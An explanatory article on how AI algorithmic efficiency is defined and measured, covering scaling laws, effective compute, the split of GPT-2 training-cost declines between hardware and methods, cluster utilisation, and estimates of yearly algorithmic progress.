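# How Research Talent Produces Algorithmic Efficiency Gains in AI, and How to Measure Them

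## What algorithmic efficiency is and who improves it

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation an AI model needs in training to reach a given level of performance. AI systems improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers and engineers find ways to get the same result with less. *AI software progress*, a topic page from the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes these savings to better algorithms, data and training techniques. The growth of these savings over time is usually called algorithmic progress, though some authors call it "software progress". Anson Ho prefers the second term in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter because much of the gain may come from better training data, which is not an algorithm.

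### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training is the process of setting the weights.

Training starts with pretraining. Developers give the network an enormous amount of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and have it predict each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is awkward to use.

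Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Post-training has traditionally needed less computation than pretraining and more human labour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and the later techniques draw them out.

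The unit for counting all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. (A chip's speed is a different quantity, operations per second.) For pretraining there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use:

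training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the algorithm works out the correction. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, use far more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with running an ordinary laptop for 30 million years, or with repeating the training run of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times.

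### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers compare pretraining methods by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale (e raised to the power of the loss). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

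Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. On a test set that OpenAI draws from its own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems had a loss of about 0.76. These values depend on the test text, so two companies with different test sets cannot directly compare theirs. Loss also does not measure everything that makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model that learns to reason step by step in post-training can become much more capable while its pretraining loss stays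 the same.

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. The one that Ho and colleagues start from, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has this form:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to finite data. Returns to scale diminish. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters would cut the second term by only about a fifth. Steady improvement through scale alone has therefore required budgets that grow by multiples.

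The formula also shows how a better method can reach the same loss with fewer operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text, since the number of operations depends only on the product N × D. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, had led developers to favour very large models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should have used more text per parameter. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change alone, which required no faster chips, cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Other methods change the network's architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), or the selection of training data.

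### Effective compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement halves, A doubles. Only ratios matter, so researchers usually pick a reference year or method and set A to 1 there. Multiplying A by training compute, T, then gives effective compute:

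effective compute = A × T

Suppose a lab has a budget of 10^24 FLOP and a standard method with A = 1. One of its researchers finds a method that reaches the same loss with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so A is now 2. The lab could use half the compute to reach the same loss, or it could use the full budget with the new method and get the model that the old method would have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the budget, to produce.

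Suppose a colleague then finds an unrelated change that cuts the remaining compute requirement by a third. That is a 1.5× gain, and if the two changes don't interfere with each other, A rises to 3. If management also triples T, effective compute is nine times its original level. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and on that scale methods and computing power have contributed equally.

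A is less well defined than T because its value depends on the level of performance at which it is measured. Cunningham and colleagues suggest GPT-2's loss as a simple benchmark, and report that the training time needed to reach it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure translates directly into A only if the chips stay the same, since faster chips also shorten training. It also describes a very small model by current standards, and the gain at the frontier may be different. The benefit of some changes, called scale-dependent innovations, grows or shrinks with the size of the training run, so their efficiency gain has to be stated for a particular scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM network. As Epoch AI reports the result, the transformer was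 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain in A of thirtyfold or more if we leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not by itself let a lab with the largest existing model train a better one.

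### From people to capability

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute (computing power used for research runs rather than the final training of a released model) together produce improvements to A. A and T together then determine how capable the next model is.

An algorithmic efficiency gain starts with someone's guess that a change to the training recipe will help. The team writes the code and trains small models with and without the change. An experiment like this, which removes or swaps one component to measure its contribution, is called an ablation. Most guesses fail, and some that succeed on small models fail on big ones. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Teams therefore put a promising change through larger, more expensive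 tests before using it in a full training run. The compute needed to develop an innovation varies enormously. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates 5.56 × 10^20 FLOP for SwiGLU, a small change to the network's layers that Meta used in its Llama 3 models, and a negligible amount for SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens.

Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers come up with experiments worth running. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how far one can replace the other. Research effort is the combined index of all the inputs.

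Several groups of people supply the labour:

- Researchers propose changes, design the experiments that test them and decide which results to trust.
- Engineers write the code that runs an idea on thousands of chips at once, and raise utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves.
- University groups publish methods that anyone can adopt, such as the attention mechanism, which Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal introduced for translation in 2014 and which Google researchers made the core of the transformer three years later.
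- Open-source contributors build shared tools and test small improvements in public, for instance in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware.

AI systems have recently joined them. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 and took part in more than 90% of it, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). OpenAI also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This work is AI labour, and it requires companies to buy computing power instead of paying salaries. It also turns the chain into a loop, since more capable models can help find the next improvement in A.

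### Methods, hardware and the return to effort

Training costs alone do not show how much of AI's improvement came from better methods and how much from better hardware. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calculated that training a model of GPT-2's standard cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 600-fold drop reflects both better methods and better hardware price-performance, meaning more operations per second for each dollar of chips.

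*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress mainly to scale, because training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold while improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of their combined contribution. Ho and colleagues also found that compute contributed more than algorithms from 2012 to 2023. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different account of the company's recent models in December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Both accounts could be right, since McCandlish was talking about recent models from one company, which considers itself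 more efficient than its rivals, and the "Secret Sauce" paper finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability.

The other question is how much more improvement extra research effort produces. The return to research effort, r, is the long-run percentage growth in A for each one per cent growth in effort. Doubling research effort eventually doubles A if r = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if r = 0.5. It is hard to estimate r because the inputs tend to grow together. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in research at the company to AI itself, according to Tadepalli's summary. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its experimental compute at the same time,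 and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half.

Forecasters need both answers. Suppose effective compute has grown twelvefold a year, and an electricity shortage then stops training runs from getting any bigger. A forecaster who attributes a factor of two each year to methods and six to compute will expect growth to slow to twofold a year, while one who assumes the opposite split will expect sixfold, even though both splits fit the same historical total. Both forecasts also assume that methods will keep improving at the old pace. That depends on whether research effort keeps growing, since the same shortage could limit experiments, and on how much A responds if it doesn't.

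*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, as a function of training compute and algorithms. In its model, investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a compute slowdown delays longer tasks both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The model rules out a runaway in which better software alone keeps accelerating the search for better software. Anyone who believes r is high enough for such a runaway would have to reject the forecast, even if they accepted all its figures for past compute growth.

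## How to separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains

Training a model of a given standard gets cheaper when chips deliver more operations per dollar, when software keeps the chips busier, or when a better method needs fewer operations. Only a cut in operations raises A, the algorithmic efficiency. To find out how much of a fall in cost belongs to A, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Fix a performance target that both the old and the new model reach, such as a loss on a particular text or a score on a particular test.
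2. Deal with the hardware. Either run both methods on the same chips, or record which chips each developer used and what they cost.
3. Count the operations that each method needs to reach the target.
4. Divide the total fall in cost by the gain in chip price-performance and by the reduction in operations. If all the inputs are right, what remains is the gain in utilisation.

The division works because the cost of a training run is

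training cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

and so, for an old run and a new one,

fall in cost = price-performance gain × utilisation gain × reduction in operations

Suppose a new method needs half the operations, and the developer runs it on chips that provide three times as many operations per dollar, at the same utilisation as before. The run costs a sixth as much, and algorithmic efficiency (A) has doubled.

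### The fixed-target method

Researchers in image recognition used to report progress as a gain in accuracy, regardless of how much computation training took. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) instead held accuracy constant and measured how much computation each newer network needed to reach it. The paper used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the paper's copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

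They then trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when each one matched AlexNet. They calculated the compute for each network by multiplying the number of operations per image, the number of images in the dataset, and the number of passes through the dataset (epochs). By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper over the same period. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost of training an AlexNet-level model almost 500-fold.

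Counting operations also shows whether a saving came from fewer epochs or from fewer operations per epoch. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in the comparison, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per epoch. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many operations per epoch, for a net 4.3-fold reduction in total operations.

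These results are sensitive to how well researchers tuned each training run for the target accuracy. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28. Had its developers stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. The standard recipe for the newer networks cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, by a factor of ten at fixed points, and many networks hit the target at exactly epoch 31, just after such a cut. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, although final accuracy barely changed. Such errors affect the yearly rate less than the total. A 30-fold gain over seven years still implies that the compute required halved about every 17 months.

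The dollar cost of training a model can fall much faster than the number of operations required. The best method matched ResNet-50's accuracy with a tenth of the original's operations. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown attribute this fall to better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation as well as better algorithms. The two factors cover different periods, so dividing 184 by ten would not isolate the contribution of hardware.

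### How fast chips get cheaper

Estimates of hardware price-performance usually adjust for inflation and use a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and generally works faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations throughout, so that old and new chips are comparable. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* uses 16-bit operations and finds that speed per chip grew 36% a year. This figure is not adjusted for price, and it leaves out further gains from specialised number formats and from tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks.

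Epoch AI (2026) estimates, in figures updated in November, that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 16 to 27 months. Newer chips cost more, but their speed has risen faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

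Prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e offers more performance per dollar than the average AI chip sold, because most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia, which charges relatively high margins. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured price-performance would jump without any change in the technology. Margins also complicate studies of the cost of running models, as opposed to training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. To isolate the algorithmic part, the paper looked only at open models, which many firms can compete to offer, and divided by the decline in hardware prices, leaving about 3× a year.

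Growth in spending on chips is a separate matter. A company that buys twice as many chips of the same kind can do twice as much training, but each dollar buys what it did before. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If price-performance supplies a factor of about 1.5, the other 3.4 has to come from larger budgets, longer runs and higher utilisation. An analyst who entered the whole fivefold growth as "hardware progress" would therefore overstate the improvement in chips more than threefold in a single year. (The two Epoch AI figures cover different periods, so the 3.4 is approximate.)

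The hardware growth rate also has to match the period being studied. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) examines the 600-fold fall Karpathy describes in the cost of a GPT-2-level model between 2019 and 2026, using an Epoch AI figure of 30% a year for hardware. Over seven years, that rate compounds to a factor of 6, which leaves a factor of 100 for everything else. The recent rate of 49% a year would compound to a factor of 16 and leave only about 37.

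Byrnes suggests that the 100× gain might be the product of 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering optimisations and 8× from better training data. Byrnes did not measure these parts separately, but offers them as a plausible breakdown of the total.

### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2024

An earlier replication of GPT-2 allows a more detailed split between algorithmic and hardware gains. Karpathy estimates that the original 2019 run cost $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 per device per hour, in figures quoted by Willison. Other estimates go up to $50,000. In 2024 Karpathy trained an equivalent model in 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The machine cost $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He aimed to match the original's score on HellaSwag, a test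 in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, starts from $50,000 and divides the fall in cost in this way:

- The total fall is $50,000 ÷ $672, or about 74×.
- Computing power became roughly 10× cheaper per operation.
- Karpathy's run used roughly 3× fewer operations. OpenAI had shown its model about 100 billion tokens, by passing through a smaller dataset some ten times, while Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens of selected educational web pages.

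Gundlach attributes the remaining gain, roughly 2.25×, to utilisation and other improvements that do not reduce the number of operations. Dividing 74 by 10 and then by 3 gives about 2.5, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The post's appendix calculates the hardware gain as 11×, and 74 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 is about 2.24. Gundlach seems to have rounded the hardware gain to 10× in the main text but kept a remainder based on 11×.

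A bigger problem is that the hardware figure uses too high a peak speed for the H100. Gundlach compares a TPU v3 device, with a peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second at $8 an hour, to an H100 with 1,979 trillion at $3.44 an hour. But *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion, half as much. Nvidia's higher 16-bit figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the values in a calculation, which ordinary training does not allow. With the lower speed, the hardware gain is only 5.5×, and the remainder doubles.

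The number of operations is also uncertain, because OpenAI never published the number of epochs. Gundlach assumes ten but quotes an Epoch AI estimate that puts the average of the plausible values at about 20, which would double the reduction in operations. The split changes a good deal with these choices, although the total stays at 74×:

| Assumptions | Cheaper chips | Fewer operations | Left over |
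|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's main text | 10× | 3× | 2.5× |
| Hardware gain from Gundlach's appendix | 11× | 3× | 2.25× |
| 16-bit peak for the H100 | 5.5× | 3× | 4.5× |
| 16-bit peak, and 20 epochs in 2019 | 5.5× | 6× | 2.3× |

Gundlach rejects 20 epochs because the remainder would then fall below one, which would imply that engineers had become worse at using their chips. That objection depends on the 11× hardware gain. With the 16-bit peak, 20 epochs leave a reasonable remainder. Choosing the number of epochs by whether it gives a sensible remainder is also somewhat circular, since the remainder is what the exercise is supposed to find. Gundlach does warn that prices and epochs could easily be off by a factor of four, and that the remainder could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

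We can calculate the total reduction in hardware without knowing the number of epochs. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* proposes measuring hardware in equivalent GPU-hours, or chip-hours weighted by each chip's theoretical speed. OpenAI used 5,376 device-hours (32 × 168), and each device had about 42% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the run took the equivalent of about 2,280 H100-hours. Karpathy's run took 192. Better methods and better utilisation together therefore reduced the hardware requirement about twelvefold. The number of epochs affects only how much of that reduction we attribute to each. If OpenAI made ten passes through its data, it used about 11% of its devices' peak speed, and if it made 20, about 22%. Karpathy's run used about 40%.

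The same figures show that hourly prices can overstate hardware gains. Tom's Hardware calls the cheaper machine the main source of the savings because its hourly price was almost 90% lower than that of OpenAI's cluster. But the eight H100s also had a lower combined peak speed than the 32 TPU devices, so the price per operation had fallen only by a factor of five or six. Karpathy's run took a seventh of the time because it needed fewer operations and used a larger share of the hardware's peak speed.

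### Why estimates of 707× and 75× can both describe GPT-2

In a note to an analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of 707× for total progress since GPT-2 and Gundlach's estimate of about 75×. The estimates differ almost tenfold because they measure different things.

Gundlach's and Whitfill's estimates cover different periods. Gundlach's is the fall in cost from $50,000 to $672, ending with Karpathy's 2024 replication. Whitfill's also includes the speedrun, in which contestants cut training time by a factor of 31 between May 2024 and March 2026. Without those two years, Whitfill's estimate would be about 23×.

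The difference in how the two estimates treat hardware works in the opposite direction. Whitfill estimates how much faster training has become on fixed hardware, so the 707× excludes gains from better chips. Gundlach's 75× is a fall in dollar cost, which includes the gain from cheaper computing power. Dividing it by the 5.5× from the 16-bit comparison leaves about 14×, and dividing it by Gundlach's own 10× leaves 7.5×. For 2019 to 2024, the comparison is therefore between 23× and roughly 7× to 14×.

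Throughput, the amount of text a chip processes per second, probably accounts for much of the rest. METR notes that Whitfill's total includes gains from a 16-bit number format called bf16 and from FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the transformer's attention step. Such gains can be very large on fixed modern hardware, because old code leaves much of a new chip's speed unused. Gundlach instead compares the costs of two actual runs, each on the chips of its day, and OpenAI's 2019 chips already had fast 16-bit arithmetic. The models may also differ, since the speedrun uses the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while the $672 run reproduced the largest, with 1.5 billion.

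When both analysts count only operations, their estimates nearly agree, and METR puts both at 1.6× to 1.7× a year. Over seven years this compounds to between 27× and 41×, so treating Whitfill's total of 707× as the growth in A would overstate it at least seventeenfold. Gundlach's figure is the relevant one for the cost of a GPT-2-level model, while Whitfill's measures how much faster a given machine could now do the job.

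### Low-precision arithmetic and faster kernels

Counting operations leaves out a good deal of engineering. In the recorded lecture *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, Karpathy cuts the time for one training step of a small GPT-2 from 1,000 milliseconds to 333 by switching to a less precise number format called TF32. The model performs essentially the same operations, so A stays the same, but the developer pays for a third as much computing time.

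Companies get similar gains on their newest chips. NVIDIA reports that its GB200 systems trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, up to 1.4 times as fast as in the previous round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The chips were the same, and the improvement came from software, including recipes for training with 4-bit numbers. This is the vendor's own account, but it shows how much a developer can gain between two benchmark rounds without buying better hardware or reducing the number of operations.

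Kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a chip, are another source of savings. FlashAttention mainly reduces the time the chip spends moving data in and out of memory. Byrnes notes that it alone made some training setups three times as fast, though others gained less. An update to a standard software library also made the NanoGPT speedrun 9% faster in 2024.

How an analyst classifies a gain from lower-precision arithmetic depends on the unit used for a chip's peak speed. Suppose a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on a chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. If the analyst still uses the 16-bit peak, utilisation appears to rise, possibly above 100%. If the analyst switches to the 8-bit peak, the gain appears as better hardware. Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations, which give more weight to operations on numbers with more bits.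 In that unit, the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

Analysts can count the same gain twice, as both algorithmic and hardware progress. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys chips with support for a shorter number format, whose engineers then work out how to train in that format without much loss of quality. Costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The company may call this algorithmic progress, while an outside analyst who looks up the new chips' peak speed counts it as hardware progress. Multiplying the company's figure by the analyst's then counts the 1.3 twice. The saving required both the chips and the engineers, and no formula can determine which deserves the credit, so an analyst can only assign it to one category and do so consistently.

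Gundlach thinks these omissions matter little for recent progress in the speedrun, where improvements other than reducing the number of operations contributed only about 1.1× in total. But the speedrun began from code that already included FlashAttention and other optimisations. Gundlach also points out that much of this engineering makes larger models possible, and comparing training costs for one small model cannot capture that benefit.

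### Utilisation on larger clusters

When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, and they do no useful work while waiting for data. Faster chips and larger clusters make this problem worse, so engineers may need to redesign the software just to keep utilisation where it was. Byrnes compares them to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

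A reply to an earlier version of Byrnes's essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists the utilisation that developers reported for several well-documented systems:

| System | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
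| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest value is less than twice the lowest, and there is little trend after 2022, although the largest cluster had more than five times as many chips as PaLM's. The reply used these figures to dispute Byrnes's earlier estimate that system optimisations had made training up to 20 times more efficient. Byrnes accepted them and now separates two comparisons. From year to year, as developers move to new hardware, utilisation hardly changes. On a fixed setup, optimisation might still give 20× over a careless first version, or 3× over code that engineers have already worked on for months. (The figures also bear on GPT-2. If Megatron-LM reached 30% in 2019, the 11% that ten epochs imply for OpenAI looks low, which is a reason to suspect that OpenAI made more passes through its data.)

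An analyst can therefore learn very little from flat utilisation about how much work engineers did. Byrnes imagines a company with 60% utilisation that buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilisation to 40%, and the engineers spend months bringing it back to 60%. An outsider sees a bigger cluster with the same utilisation as before, and concludes that compute grew but the software did not improve.

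The company, however, may record the recovery from 40% to 60% as a 1.5× algorithmic gain. Suppose it doubled its number of chips. The number of operations it can actually perform has also doubled, because utilisation ended where it started. If the company multiplies that doubling by the engineers' 1.5×, it will report a threefold gain when the real gain was twofold. Byrnes would count the engineers' work as compute, which avoids this error. This is also the simplest choice for anyone who uses effective compute, because T is the number of operations a run actually performs and so already reflects utilisation.

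Suppose a company doubles its usable compute by buying twice the chips and having its engineers improve the software so that utilisation stays at 60% instead of falling to 40%. Crediting the whole doubling to hardware is a poor choice for anyone who wants to know what research and engineering labour achieves, because the engineers' salaries then appear as a cost with no result. The alternative is to ask what would have happened without them. At 40% utilisation, twice the chips would have provided only 1.33 times as much usable compute, so the purchase contributed 1.33× and the engineering a further 1.5×. Companies seldom publish the 40% figure, so somebody has to run the old software on the new cluster to find it.

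Gains from utilisation are also limited. A company that already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most, and number formats cannot get shorter than one bit. Engineers can recover the utilisation lost with each new cluster every time the company expands. But a forecast that assumes better utilisation will keep multiplying the output of the same chips every year will soon exceed the chips' peak speed.

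## How to estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress

The GPT-2 runs of 2019 and 2024 show the gain for one model over five years. To estimate a yearly rate for language models in general, analysts usually collect published results for many models, including each model's training compute, performance and release date. They can then track how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls, or fit a formula that predicts performance from scale and date.

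Studies give the result either as a halving time or as a yearly factor. If the compute requirement halves every h months, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows each year by

yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

Halving every 8 months means 2^1.5, or about 2.8× a year. Halving every 16 months means about 1.7×.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

An analyst who uses this method goes through four steps:

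1. Choose a level of performance. In practice this is a narrow band of scores, because few models have exactly the same one.
2. List the models in that band, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep each model that needed less compute than all the earlier ones.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against the date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly rate.

Suppose the least compute needed to train a model to a certain score was 8 × 10^23 FLOP in January 2023, 3 × 10^23 a year later and 5 × 10^22 in January 2025. The requirement fell 16-fold in two years, so the trend line gives a fourfold gain per year, although the individual years give 2.7× and 6×. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which by the same calculation is 1.7× per year. They knew the compute because they trained the networks themselves,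 while most later analysts have had to estimate it.

The method assumes very little, but it leaves few models to work with. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho gives an extreme case in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. At another capability level, the fitted line gave 30,000× a year. Ho treats such results as outliers and relies more on the median across many levels, but they reduce Ho's trust in the method.

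Analysts can also hold compute fixed and compare scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Analysts can use the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same score. This implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

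Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu introduced the statistical method in 2022, for image recognition. They fitted a formula based on scaling laws to the results of many networks and found that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, or 2.5× a year. Ho and colleagues, a group that included both of them, then adapted the approach to language models. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its error terms shrink over time:

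L = E + (a / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (b / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

As in the original law, L is the loss, E the part of it that no model can remove, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while a, b, α and β are fitted constants. The time terms add these symbols:

- Y is the publication date in years, including fractions of a year, and Y₀ is a reference year.
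- α_year and β_year are the yearly rates at which the two errors shrink when N and D stay the same.
- e is the constant 2.718.

A model published later therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Its "effective" number of parameters is N × e^((α_year/α) × (Y − Y₀)), and its effective data follows the same pattern with β. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add:

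growth rate of A = α_year/α + β_year/β

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ growth rate of A

Suppose α and β are both 0.3, α_year is 0.1 and β_year is 0.2. At a fixed size, the first error then shrinks by about 10% a year and the second by about 18%. The growth rate of A is 0.1/0.3 + 0.2/0.3 = 1, so A grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each year, and the halving time is 8.3 months. Because returns to scale diminish, a developer who wanted these modest reductions from scale alone would need nearly three times as much compute each year as the year before.

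Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the formula requires. The main analysis used at most three models from any paper, so a single research group could not dominate the result.

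They then compared about 90 versions of the formula by cross-validation. They fitted each version to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the model left out, and repeated this for each model. Their preferred version has a separate a and b for each test text but uses the same exponents and yearly rates for all texts. It also sets E to zero, because the data were too weak to estimate it.

In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7× reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. In the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference, the central estimate is still about eight months, but the 90% interval is 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× per year. Ho explains that the later interval uses updated data. (It is labeled a 95% interval in the newsletter but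 a 90% interval in the conference paper.) Quoting the preprint's narrower range overstates how precisely this method estimates the rate.

The interval is wide partly because researchers who published a better method often trained a bigger model as well, which makes it hard to tell which of the two lowered the loss. The formula also cannot distinguish better training data from algorithms that make better use of the same data. Versions of the formula with exponents that change over time predicted the results almost as well, so it is unclear from the data whether new methods save the same share of compute at every scale. This uncertainty matters because some innovations are scale-dependent.

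Long extrapolations magnify these uncertainties. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute between 2014 and 2023. If the compute required halved every 8.4 months, the gain over those nine years would be about 7,400-fold. A 22,000-fold gain implies a halving time of about 7.5 months, which is well within the uncertainty. The dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues warn against assuming that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

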